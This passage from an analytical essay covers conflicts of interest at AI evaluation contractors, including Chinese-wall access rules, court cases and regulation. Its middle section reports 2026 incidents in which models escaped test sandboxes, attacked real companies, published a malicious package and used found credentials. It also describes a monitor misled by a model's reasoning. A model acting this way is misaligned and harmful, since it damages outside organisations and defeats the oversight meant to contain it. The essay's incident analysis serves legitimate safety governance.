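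Neither company has published those protections, which may include a technical check that stops SpaceX from collecting answers for training, or may only be firmer contract wording. The financial terms are also secret, as Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* noted, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI came to trust SpaceX more or wanted the revenue. Either way, the right to cancel helped OpenAI. Without it, OpenAI would probably have had to wait for the contract to expire or for SpaceX to break it, and would have had much less bargaining power.

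### Firms that test what they help to build

An evaluator reviews its own work when it tests a model it helped to train or protect. Its staff tend to look for the weaknesses they thought of when they built the defences, and may miss the ones they overlooked then. A bad result would also embarrass the firm by showing that its earlier work had failed.

Irregular does both kinds of work. It runs sealed test environments in which developers' models attempt cyberattacks, and Nevo told Globes that the company was also improving models' defensive abilities and "assisting in their training to make them safer". He did not say whether the same employees do both, or whether Irregular tests defences it has helped to build. Any overlap could be small, but a reader of an Irregular test report would still want to know about it.

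Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that models had got out of Irregular's environment and onto the internet. Irregular also took part in reviewing what had happened. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, admitted a configuration error, and Nevo attributed one of the Anthropic cases to a combination of Anthropic's and Irregular's settings. That may well be right, but both companies had a stake in the answer.

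Depending on a developer for revenue can bias an evaluator's judgement, even if the evaluator has never helped train a model. The developer usually chooses who tests its model and can choose someone else next time. If each of the fictional firm's five clients pays the same, developer A provides 20 per cent of the revenue. But the firm also needs A's permission to tune A's model for banks P and Q, so A could put three of the five contracts, or 60 per cent of the revenue, at risk. The person writing the report on A's next model knows this figure, and may soften a sentence or leave a doubtful finding for later even if nobody at A makes a threat.

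Irregular's finances are private, but the firm depends heavily on a few developers. In September 2026 Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, which the company did not confirm. That is $30 million for each of its 50 employees, so the investors must expect its business to grow a great deal. Nevo said that Irregular had lost no clients over the escapes and was discussing closer partnerships with them. The developers may have stayed because they thought nobody else could do the work as well, or because they wanted a helpful supplier more than an independent critic. The published facts do not show which. Irregular also works for governments, which gives it some income that does not depend on pleasing a developer.

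Evaluators can credibly reply that only firms close to the developers have the access and skill to test well. Outsiders with brief or query-only access can miss dangerous abilities, and people who have built defences know where they tend to fail. Nevo said that even major security firms' tools probably fall short, because models get round them in ways the tools cannot detect, and that his staff do some of the work by hand. On this view, banning everyone with commercial ties would leave testing to independent people who cannot do it well.

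The reply is right that testers need deep access, but a developer can give that access to a firm that sells it no other services. A close commercial relationship doesn't guarantee deep access either, since Irregular could not see Anthropic's instructions. The point about skill is harder to answer, because few people have the skill and most of them probably acquired it by working for developers. But a person who once strengthened A's model can use that experience to test B's. The conflict arises when a firm tests what it has just worked on, and a rule against only that would exclude far fewer experts than a ban on all commercial ties. Financial auditors already face a similar restriction on selling other services to the companies they audit.

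### Selling one client's work to another

Reuse is often good practice. To compare models from developers A and B, an evaluator has to ask their models the same questions. Shared equipment also saves money. Lahav told Globes that Irregular runs models from various developers in a single operating environment, sometimes with hundreds of copies of a model at once. The configuration error was in that environment. Clients who know that a tool belongs to the contractor have little reason to object when others use it.

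A conflict arises when the contractor sells one client something that another client paid for or supplied. Suppose developer A pays the fictional firm to write 400 accounting problems with model answers, and the firm then sells the set to B as training data. B gets the work A funded at a discount and learns what A was trying to teach its model. If A was using the problems as a test, B's model may also score well on them because it has seen the answers, and anyone who compares the two models on those problems will overrate B's.

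Musk's admission that xAI used outputs from OpenAI's models to train a competing model shows why developers care about these conflicts. xAI was a user of OpenAI's models, not its contractor, but a data supplier could do the same with less effort because it already has the examples and doesn't need to extract them from a finished model.

Contractors cannot forget everything they learn from a client, and clients would not want them to, because they hire firms for the experience gained from earlier clients. But it is hard to separate that general expertise from a particular client's secrets. A firm can help distinguish them by asking whether it could have learned the same thing without that client, and whether the knowledge reveals anything about the client's model or plans.

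| What the firm has | Whose it is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A way of writing grading instructions so that different graders agree | The firm's | It comes from many jobs and reveals nothing about any one client |
| Test questions the firm wrote at its own expense before A hired it | The firm's | A paid for the results of the test |
| A weakness found in an open-weight model | Nobody's secret | Anyone can download the model and repeat the test |
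| A weakness found in A's unreleased model | A's | The firm could find it only through A's access |
| A scoring rule written with A's staff for its next model | A's | It shows what A wants the model to learn |
| A hunch, formed on A's project, that a training method will fail | Disputed | Other engineers may share it, but A paid for the failed attempt |

A contract can assign any of these differently, and it should name them in advance. The firm can also date and file its own methods and questions before a project begins. If A later accuses it of selling A's test to B, the firm can show which questions it had before A's project began. Dated files don't help with the hunch in the last row, which exists only in the engineer's head. The practical remedy is to keep the engineer off B's project until A's information has lost most of its value.

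### Consent, separation and refusal

Consent works when the client giving it is the one who would bear the harm and knows enough to judge the risk. Reusing a client's material fits both conditions well. If client A owns the accounting problems, it can allow the firm to sell them to client B and ask for part of the price. But people who rely on test scores have not consented, so the firm would still have to stop using those problems as a test.

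Developers can also agree to share an evaluator, but to get B's consent, the firm has to tell B that it works for a rival, which A may consider confidential. Leaving out A's name does little to hide A's identity when there are only a handful of frontier developers. The firm therefore needs A's permission before it asks B, and if A refuses, it has to turn B down.

Consent alone would not keep A's plans from B, so the firm also needs to put different people on the two projects and prevent each team from opening the other's files. The same measures suit the two banks. They are least effective at the top of the firm, where somebody usually oversees every project. Scale could isolate its customers' data, but its chief executive presumably still knew what each customer was buying.

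A contractor that changes owner needs new consent from its clients, because they agreed to work with a firm that belonged to someone else. Separation may be enough if a rival of a client has bought a small stake and has no say in how the contractor runs. It protects clients much less after a full takeover, since the new owner can change the rules or replace the people who enforce them. Clients then need either technical protection that the owner cannot switch off or a right to leave that they negotiated before the sale.

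Neither remedy works for self-review. The developer will usually let a friendly firm test work the firm did itself, but customers and governments also rely on the result, and nobody has asked them. Separate teams for building and testing would help with shared blind spots, but both would still work for a firm that profits from a good result. The firm should turn down one of the two jobs. Dependence on developers' money is harder to avoid, because few others currently pay for this kind of testing. An evaluator can at least take its fee before it delivers the findings, and publish what share of its revenue each developer provides or controls. The fictional firm would have to report 60 per cent for A.

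## When one contractor's error reaches several developers

A contractor can also harm rival clients without favouring any of them. In 2026, some of Irregular's test environments were connected to the internet when none should have been, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google escaped and got into real organisations' systems. This was a shared-contractor failure, in which one fault at a contractor harms several clients at once.

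### What the models did

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers supply models with reduced safeguards for this work because filters against hacking would hide what a model can do. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told that they had no internet access.

One of the tests had another flaw. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's engineers invented a name for the target company without noticing that it matched a little-known real domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real company, which had weak security.

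Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the company with the matching name, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but continued the attack.

In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 found simulated instructions telling staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it, and Mythos used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it determined that the company was not part of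 the exercise.

These three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic had searched, or about one in 23,500. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, bringing the count to seven runs. The first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained the January case, and Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Dividing seven by either total would therefore give a meaningless rate. Irregular puts its own rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

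| Developer | What its models did | Runs affected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four incidents | 7 | From January |
| OpenAI | Broke into a real site with the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for it | No figure given | No date given |
| Meta | Broke into one outside company | No figure given | No date given |
| Google | Got into three companies' systems | No figure given | May |

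Google's case also began with a real company that shared a fictional one's name. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Gemini guessed a password at the real company. It then searched the web for the name and found public files containing other companies' credentials, which it used to enter two more systems. Irregular wrote that the matching domain affected "a few" of its customers, so models from rival developers may well have broken into the same small company.

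In a separate incident in July that did not involve Irregular, OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face after escaping from one of OpenAI's own tests through a previously unknown software flaw.

### How each side explains it

The companies agree that the test machines had internet access they should not have had. In July, Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and accepted that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs. OpenAI (2026) attributed its case to a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment. Google blamed a bug in that environment, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Irregular admitted a human oversight in choosing the name but was vaguer about the connection. It said that realistic tests sometimes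 need internet access, and promised a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its clients.

Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, was more direct at a conference in London on November 3. He blamed human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported, and said that staff had not set up the "isolation guards" as intended for these tests. The time pressure is believable, since Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results. Lahav also called the repair straightforward and said it was done on "the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day the problem came to light, because Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January and Google's were in May, so some tests had an open connection over a period of at least three months.

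Lahav has published few technical details, so an outsider cannot tell whether one setting stayed wrong all that time or people repeated the mistake as they built new tests. Correcting a single setting would fix the first problem, but a repeated mistake will probably recur the next time somebody has 48 hours to prepare a test.

Irregular has also insisted that the cases arose from a single evaluation scenario and are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic's account contradicts the claim of a single scenario, because its first three incidents each used a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, argued in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several break-ins one incident. He is right as far as the victims are concerned, but the shared cause matters for judging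 the developers. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, pointed out that if four developers had separately lost control of their models, the lesson would be about what models can do, whereas one badly configured environment is a problem of managing a supplier.

Irregular's error gave every client's model the same opportunity, but how much harm followed depended partly on how each developer had trained its model. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the model's recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the open connection. Google, by contrast, says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

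### From discovery to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack, which prompts Anthropic to search its own tests |
| July 23 | Anthropic finds signs of internet access and stops all its hacking tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI; Google and Meta also hear from Irregular in late July |
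| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its report |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its report; Meta confirms its own case the same week |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its account |
| September | Anthropic reports its fourth incident; Google confirms its three on September 18 |

None of the five companies noticed the break-ins while they were happening, although Anthropic's runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Irregular explained that its logs are full of attacks because the models are there to attack, and that the trouble usually came hundreds of steps into a run. That makes it hard to spot an unauthorized attack among legitimate ones. It is a weaker excuse for missing the outside connection, because no traffic should leave a sealed network. An alarm for traffic to any outside address would not have required anyone to work out what the model was doing.

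A different weakness is that a model's reasoning can mislead software that reads it. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors over the Mythos transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as fake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did catch a problem by monitoring the network. In a test that began on July 25, it deliberately gave models internet access, and they went beyond what it had authorised. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days later, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Of the 19 events AISI found, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's model had left in public view, and no person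 had passed the token between them.

Anthropic took four days to tell Irregular after it first saw signs of internet access. It had stopped its own tests at once, but Irregular could not act for its other clients until it knew about the fault. No published account mentions a break-in during those days. Still, Anthropic could have called on July 23 to say that Irregular's machines seemed to be online, and sent the details later.

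Of the companies that chose to delay disclosure, Google waited the longest. It learned of its incidents in late July and confirmed them about seven weeks later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Google said it had no need to announce them because its safety measures had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is not very convincing, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered the three companies' systems.

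Slow disclosure is common, though. Manifold Security, which sells protection against misbehaving AI agents, counted 59 public incidents for IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* and found a median of 70 days between the first harmful action and disclosure. Google's cases took at least 110 days on that measure, but Google did not know about them for roughly half of that time.

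### Warning one client without exposing another

A contractor that learns of a fault from client A needs to warn client B, whose tests may have the same fault. But the evidence comes from A's confidential work, and the warning could reveal that A's unreleased model has broken into someone else's database.

Irregular seems to have handled the private warnings fairly well. It told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic, and OpenAI wrote on August 4 that Irregular had also informed it of related incidents involving other developers. Anthropic had already published by then, so Irregular may not have revealed a secret.

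Irregular's public statements were less satisfactory. In early August, a reporter asked whether the fault had affected any clients besides the three already known, and a spokesperson declined to go into further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular's later statement shows that it had already notified every relevant developer, including Google. In mid-August it wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, although Google had not done so. Irregular's silence about Google protected that client's confidentiality but left the public with the wrong count. It also spared Irregular a fourth round of bad press, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more.

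Much of the difficulty disappears if the contractor separates its own fault from what happened to the client. A badly configured network belongs to the contractor, which can describe it without asking A. What A's model did on that network is A's information. Suppose A tells the fictional 12-person firm on July 27 that its test network is online. The firm could send B this notice the same day:

> Between May 4 and today, machines in our second test network could connect to the public internet, although our test instructions said they could not. You ran 1,800 tests on that network in this period. We closed the connection at 2 p.m. and have stopped all tests there. Please keep your transcripts and check them for connections to addresses outside the range we gave you. We will send you a list of your affected runs by Wednesday.

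B now knows what to stop, what to keep and where to look. The notice omits A's name, model and number of runs, and the organisations its model attacked. The firm can find B's affected runs in its own logs, so it needs nothing from A's transcripts. It should send every client that used the network the same wording at the same hour, changing only the number of tests, because an earlier or more detailed message to one client would give the others a clue.

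A notice does little to hide who found the fault when the firm has only two developers among its clients. B may guess that it was A, although the firm might also have found the fault during a routine check. It helps if both developers have agreed in advance to such notices and to a deadline for them. A has good reason to agree, since B may find the next fault.

The contractor can leave out A's details only when B can protect itself without them. Irregular's clients could, because the models had used an open connection. If A's model had escaped through an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack, B might need to know the method, which would be confidential and dangerous to share. The contractor could then shut the network for everyone at once and explain the method after A and the maker of the faulty software had agreed how to share it. Irregular similarly wants companies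 to agree in advance on rules for sharing transcripts.

The organisations that the models broke into also need a warning, and they have no contract with anyone involved. Neither of the two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. A victim needs to know which credentials to replace and what data the model saw, but not which model it was. If several developers' models attacked the same company, the contractor may be the only one that can tell the company, because each developer sees only its own runs.

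### One contractor or four

Spreading the work among several contractors would stop one error from reaching every developer. Suppose each contractor has a 5 per cent chance of such an error in any year, and four developers can either each hire a different contractor or all hire the same one.

| Outcome in one year | Four separate contractors | One shared contractor |
|---|---|---|
| At least one developer affected | 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% | 5% |
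| Two or more affected | 1.4% | 5% |
| All four affected | 0.05⁴ = 0.000625% | 5% |
| Average number affected | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 |

When four developers use separate contractors instead of sharing one, it is more likely that at least one developer is harmed in a given year, but far less likely that all four are. The average harm is the same, but with a shared contractor it is concentrated in rare years that affect all four developers.

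The 5 per cent is illustrative, and the comparison assumes that every contractor is equally careful, that a fault at a shared contractor reaches all its clients, and that faults at separate contractors are independent. The last assumption is the least realistic, because separate firms may rent machines from the same cloud company or install the same open-source tool, as many companies did with LiteLLM before the Mercor breach. If one percentage point of each firm's 5 per cent comes from a cause that affects all four firms at once, the chance that all four developers are affected rises to about 1 per cent. This is some 1,600 times the figure in the table, but still only a fifth of the risk with a shared contractor.

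Four firms might also be less careful than one. Splitting Irregular's 50 employees four ways would leave about 12 in each firm, and each firm would have to build and guard its own test environment. If that raised each firm's yearly chance of a fault to 10 per cent, the average number of developers affected would double to 0.4, and the chance that at least one was affected would reach 34 per cent. The firms would struggle to hire more people because few have the skills, and new firms would make their early mistakes while working with powerful models.

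The arithmetic also leaves out an advantage of sharing an evaluator. Google learned of its May break-ins because Anthropic searched its own transcripts and told Irregular, which then found the others. If Google had used a different evaluator, Anthropic's search might have prompted Google to look, but nobody could have told it what had happened in its own tests.

However, developers that share an evaluator can all lose it at once. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Irregular stopped the affected tests and then cut off internet access for every model it tests. That was sensible, but it made the tests less realistic for all its clients. A longer halt to testing would have forced them to choose between delaying their models and releasing them with less testing.

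The case for spreading the work therefore depends on which harm matters most. A company whose database a model has entered is no better off because the other developers' models caused no harm that month, so spreading the work among less experienced firms could easily make things worse for outsiders. A better reason to spread it is to keep tests going. If the four developers all divided their work between the same two evaluators, the chance that at least one evaluator had a fault would be 9.75 per cent a year, but the other could usually continue testing while the faulty one made repairs.

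A developer that stays with one evaluator can add its own block on outgoing traffic. If the evaluator's block and the developer's each failed 5 per cent of the time, independently, both would fail only 0.25 per cent of the time. In Anthropic's case the failures would not have been independent, because both companies believed that the environment was offline and neither checked. Someone at the developer therefore has to try to reach an outside address from the test machine before each set of runs. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, which it announced on August 31 along with new requirements for outside testers.

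### How financial regulators treat shared suppliers

Banks have a similar problem because many of them rely on the same few cloud companies, which are hard to replace. European regulators have responded mainly by supervising the most important suppliers directly, while leaving each bank responsible for its choice of supplier.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The European supervisory authorities use these registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on and could not easily replace, and can designate them as critical. An overseer can then demand documents from a critical supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of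 the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators require these suppliers to report serious incidents to them and to the financial firms affected. A supplier therefore doesn't have to decide whether loyalty to one client prevents it from warning another.

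Neither regime was designed for a firm with 50 employees. A full programme of inspections could take up much of such a firm's time, and might also entrench established firms, since newcomers would find the paperwork harder to pay for. But DORA's test of how many firms depend on a supplier, and how easily they could replace it, would suit an evaluator like Irregular much better than a test of size.

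Two parts of these regimes would place little burden on an evaluator. With a confidential register of who tests whose reduced-safeguard models, an authority would have known that four developers relied on Irregular, which the public had to piece together from announcements spread over seven weeks. A duty to warn every affected client within a fixed time would settle the question of loyalty before an incident. Who should run such a scheme is less clear. AISI knows the work better than most public bodies, but it conducts the same kind of tests and had an incident of its own that summer, so it would be supervising its peers while bound by the same rules.

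## Rules for keeping client teams apart

A contractor that serves rival clients needs rules about which of its staff may see which client's files. Accountants, banks and law firms have had such rules for decades, because their clients also compete or face each other in lawsuits. People in those professions long called the separation a "Chinese wall", and many now call it an "information barrier" or "ethical wall". *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the version that market analysts follow into rules precise enough for a computer to enforce.

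### The read rule

Brewer and Nash arrange a firm's information in three layers. The lowest layer is individual files. All the files about one company form a company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. A new employee may open any file first. After that, they may open any other file in the same dataset and one dataset from each other class. They may never open a second dataset in the same class, so they cannot learn the secrets of two competitors.

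The fictional 12-person firm has two obvious conflict classes: developers A and B, and banks P and Q. Defence ministry M can form a third class by itself for now. Suppose an engineer called Ruth has tested A's unreleased model. She may not open B's files, but she may open P's, and after that she may not open Q's. If she had started with B and Q, she could not open A's or P's files.

Most access systems check a person's clearance and a file's label. This one must also record what the person has opened before. Brewer and Nash give the example of a manager who wants an analyst to take over from a sick colleague. The manager needs to know whether the analyst has ever opened a rival's files, which a list of current permissions doesn't show. Similarly, if the engineer who tunes P's model falls ill, nobody who has seen Q's records can step in, even briefly.

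The firm needs at least as many people as there are companies in its largest conflict class, because each company's dataset needs a reader and no one may read two datasets in the same class. The fictional firm's largest class has two companies, so two people could in theory serve all five clients, one taking A, P and M and the other B and Q.

The number of people needed can be higher in practice, because people may choose badly which files to open. Brewer and Nash imagine five analysts who each cover a different car maker but have all opened the files of the same oil company, which leaves no one to work for its rival. If P's project starts first and everyone at the fictional firm looks at it, the firm has to turn Q away or hire someone new. A small firm should therefore assign people to clients before anyone opens a file.

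### The write rule

The read rule doesn't stop a secret from passing between teams through a third client's files. Suppose Ruth works for A and for P, a bank, and her colleague Karl works for B and P. Neither has broken the rule. While testing A's next model, Ruth notices that it often misreads tables of figures. P plans to move to that model, so to help the bank she adds a note to its tuning instructions advising the team to avoid tables. Karl opens the instructions and learns about a weakness in an unreleased model that competes with B's.

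Brewer and Nash block this route with a second rule. A person may write to a client's files only if that person cannot read any other client's confidential files. Ruth can read A's files, so she cannot add anything to P's. They prove that confidential information never leaves its own dataset when both rules are in force. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) confirmed Brewer and Nash's theorems with proof software in *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, though they had to tighten some of the definitions first.

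Fine-tuning a model also counts as writing, because a training job reads a client's records and produces new weights. A model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data, so an adapter trained on P's records belongs in P's dataset, and anyone who queries it is in effect reading P's files. The firm can't save time by starting Q's adapter from P's, because the result would contain both banks' information and no one at the firm could use it without breaking the read rule.

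A's released model counts as public because anyone can buy access to it, so both banks' teams may use it. A's unreleased model and any confidential tuning notes that A gives the firm belong in A's dataset.

Brewer and Nash make an exception for "sanitised" information, which everyone may read because nobody can tell which company it came from. A contractor could use this exception to share general lessons, such as a way of writing grading instructions. Brewer and Nash assume that information can be disguised this way, but note that it takes enough data to stop readers from working out the source. The fictional firm could perhaps conceal the source if it were one of dozens of banks, but not if it were one of only two developers.

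### Why the strict rule stops people working

Under the write rule, anyone who has read two clients' confidential files can no longer write to any client's files. Sandhu (1992), in *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy*, considered this unacceptable for any system used for more than reading. Capozucca and colleagues show that a user can lose write access in the middle of a task. Suppose Ruth is halfway through a report for client A when she opens one of client P's files. She can then read both clients' files but can no longer save changes to her report or write anything for P.

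Sandhu traces the problem to a confusion between people and the programs they run. The write rule is meant to stop a Trojan horse, a malicious program hidden in ordinary software, from copying A's files into P's while Ruth is logged in. Restricting each login session is enough to prevent this. Ruth can log in for A or for P, and in a session for A, her programs can read and write A's files but cannot open P's. The system still keeps a record of everything Ruth has read, so none of her sessions can open the files of B or Q.

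Sandhu also allows a document to draw on both A and P. It gets a label naming both clients, and only someone entitled to read both can open it. A document that mixed A with B would get a label that lets no one open it.

His solution works well against malicious software and careless copying, but it can't stop people from using what they remember. Ruth can learn about the tables in a session for A, log out, log in for P and type the same note. Sandhu accepts this, arguing that a firm has to trust its consultants as individuals because one who wants to leak a secret can always use the telephone. His argument is reasonable for deliberate leaks, which no write rule can prevent, but less convincing for Ruth, who means no harm and may not realise that her advice to the bank came from A's confidential test. The strict rule would have stopped her from writing the note.

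The fictional firm's choice depends on how many people each version requires:

| Rules in force | Fewest people, with one per client | Fewest people, with two per client |
|---|---|---|
| Read rule only | 2 | 4 |
| Read rule and strict write rule | 5 | 10 |
| Read rule and Sandhu's sessions | 2 | 4 |
| Strict rule for A and B, sessions for P, Q and M | 4 | 8 |

Two people per client is a sensible minimum, in case one falls ill. The strict rule then takes up ten of the firm's 12 employees, because everyone who writes for a client has to work for that client alone. Under the compromise in the last row, the people who test unreleased models do nothing else, and the others can serve two clients through separate sessions. This protects the developers' secrets, which employees are the most likely to carry to another client as hunches, and leaves four people to run the office and cover for absences.

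Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, proposed relaxing the write rule and adding more walls instead. Presumably, Ruth in the fictional firm could then write her note for P, but P's files would count as containing A's information, so Karl would lose access to his own project. In a small firm, a few such notes could leave nobody able to work for P.

### What courts expect of a barrier

Computer records of what people open don't capture what they tell each other in conversation. English courts have had to decide whether a firm's barrier would stop people from talking, usually because a former client wanted the firm to stop working for a new client.

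The leading case is the House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). Between 1996 and 1998, the accounting firm KPMG helped Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a lawsuit. The 168 people at the firm who worked on his affairs learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it. In July 1998, about two months after that work ended, Brunei's state investment agency asked KPMG to trace money that had left its funds. The prince had once chaired the agency, and the investigation was likely to lead to him. KPMG took the job without telling him or asking for his consent.

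KPMG did put up a barrier. It chose staff who confirmed they held none of the prince's confidential information. They did most of the work in Brunei and the rest in a restricted room, in a different building from the department that had worked for him. They used separate servers, and KPMG deleted its electronic records of the earlier project. Its solicitors interviewed the new team and contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, all of whom said they had not discussed his confidential affairs outside their own team. The solicitors could not trace another 23 who had left the firm. Of the roughly 50 people on the new job, 11 had done some work for the prince, though KPMG said none of them knew anything confidential.

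The judges still stopped KPMG. Lord Millett, who gave the main reasons, held that a firm has to keep a client's information confidential, and that taking all reasonable steps to do so is not enough. He concluded that a court should step in unless it is satisfied that there is no risk of disclosure (O'Hanlon, 1999, *Tuesday Law Report*). Only a real risk counts, but the firm has to show that there is none, because information moves around inside a firm unless somebody takes special measures to stop it. Lord Hope added that a client may find it very hard to prove afterwards how a secret got out.

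KPMG failed mainly because it improvised a barrier for one job, inside a single department where people moved between projects. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes Lord Millett's contrast with financial firms, where good practice calls for permanent arrangements between separate departments. The ruling worried other accountants. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reports that the ruling called for firms to separate their departments physically, even in dining areas. It also reports that one City lawyer thought a barrier inside a single department would be very difficult to set up.

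Three months later, in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), a High Court judge took a more practical view. The accounting firm Robson Rhodes had been helping investors at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, to sue the auditors Pannell Kerr Forster. It then announced that it would merge with the auditors. Mr Justice Laddie said the crucial question was whether a barrier would work. He said that if it did, it made no difference when the firm had put it up, although a permanent barrier was more likely to succeed.

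The judge let the merger go ahead under strict conditions. Until the lawsuits ended, the three people at Robson Rhodes who knew the investors' secrets could not work on the same premises as anyone on the other side of the case, or have any professional contact with them. The firm had to hand its documents to its solicitors and delete its electronic records, and the investors could send an independent auditor to check its computers. If the auditor found a breach, the firm would pay for the inspection. The judge refused to forbid social contact because he thought that, once the people no longer worked together, the risk of a leak at a Christmas party was too fanciful.

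A court can accept a barrier even when a firm puts it up late. In the Court of Appeal case *Gus Consulting GmbH v Leboeuf Lamb Greene & Macrae* (2006), six lawyers had moved to LeBoeuf Lamb's London office and brought a case against an investment bank. LeBoeuf's conflict check had missed that the bank was a former client. The firm put up its barrier only after the lawyers had arrived, and later promised to seat the two groups on different floors. It also promised to repeat its instructions to staff, check the barrier and confirm both to the bank in writing every April and October. The firm won narrowly, partly because its work for the bank was seven or eight years old. The appeal judges shared the trial judge's doubts about whether the firm should have taken the case.

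A small firm can run a credible barrier too. In *Glencairn v PS Inc* (2020), Virtuoso, a small firm of solicitors, had defended one maker of whisky glasses and was now defending another against the same claimant. One team worked in London and the other in Leeds, and encryption kept the Leeds team out of the London team's files. The Court of Appeal let Virtuoso keep acting in the second case. But the claimant had never been Virtuoso's client, so it had to prove that the barrier didn't work (Legal Futures, *Court of Appeal upholds law firm’s Chinese wall*). An evaluator would be in a weaker position, because A and B are both its clients.

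An English court might not hold an AI evaluator to the standard that KPMG failed to meet. KPMG conceded that its work on the prince's lawsuit put it in the same position as a solicitor, but testing a model is not legal work. The cases also involved former clients, whereas a contractor usually serves rival clients at the same time. Courts have been less strict when clients know that their agent also acts for competitors. Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* gives the example of estate agents, who may keep each seller's information from the others. A developer that wants the stricter protection should ask for it in the contract.

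The judges took tacit knowledge seriously. The *Glencairn* judgment quotes a New Zealand court's worry that a lawyer might notice an opponent's body language during a mediation and later use it unconsciously. In the LeBoeuf case, the bank's barrister feared that a raised eyebrow could give information away. An engineer poses the same risk by looking doubtful when client B mentions a training method that client A has abandoned. A promise of silence doesn't prevent these unintended signals, which is why the judge in the investors' case wanted the accountants in different premises.

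### Banks and government suppliers

In these cases a client had to go to court after a conflict arose, but financial regulation makes firms prepare in advance. Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires brokers and dealers to establish, maintain and enforce written policies to prevent the misuse of important nonpublic information. The policies have to be reasonably designed for the firm's business, which is a less strict standard than Lord Millett's. But a firm can break the law just by having poor procedures, so a regulator can act even if no one has leaked or traded on a secret.

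A good barrier can also protect the firm. Brewer and Nash reported that the London stock exchange's rules on barriers had the force of law, and that a firm could use proof of a properly run barrier as a defence against certain criminal charges. Evaluators lack that incentive to run barriers properly if their clients ask about them only after something has gone wrong.

US government contracting goes beyond secrets. Its rules on organisational conflicts of interest cover three situations, and separate teams solve only one of them.

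| Conflict | How it could arise at the fictional firm | Do separate teams help? |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | While working for M, the firm sees a rival contractor's prices and then bids against it | Yes, if the people preparing the bid never see the prices |
| Biased ground rules | The firm writes M's requirements for a testing contract and then bids for that contract | Hardly, because the firm can still write rules that suit it |
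| Impaired objectivity | M asks the firm to judge a model that the firm helped to tune | No, because both teams work for a firm that gains from a good result |

Under long-standing bid-protest decisions in the United States, a barrier between teams can cure unequal access to information but is almost irrelevant to impaired objectivity. The usual remedy for biased ground rules is to bar the firm that wrote the requirements from bidding. A contractor that responds to questions about conflicts only by describing its separate teams is therefore addressing just the first of these three problems.

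### When the clients are not competitors

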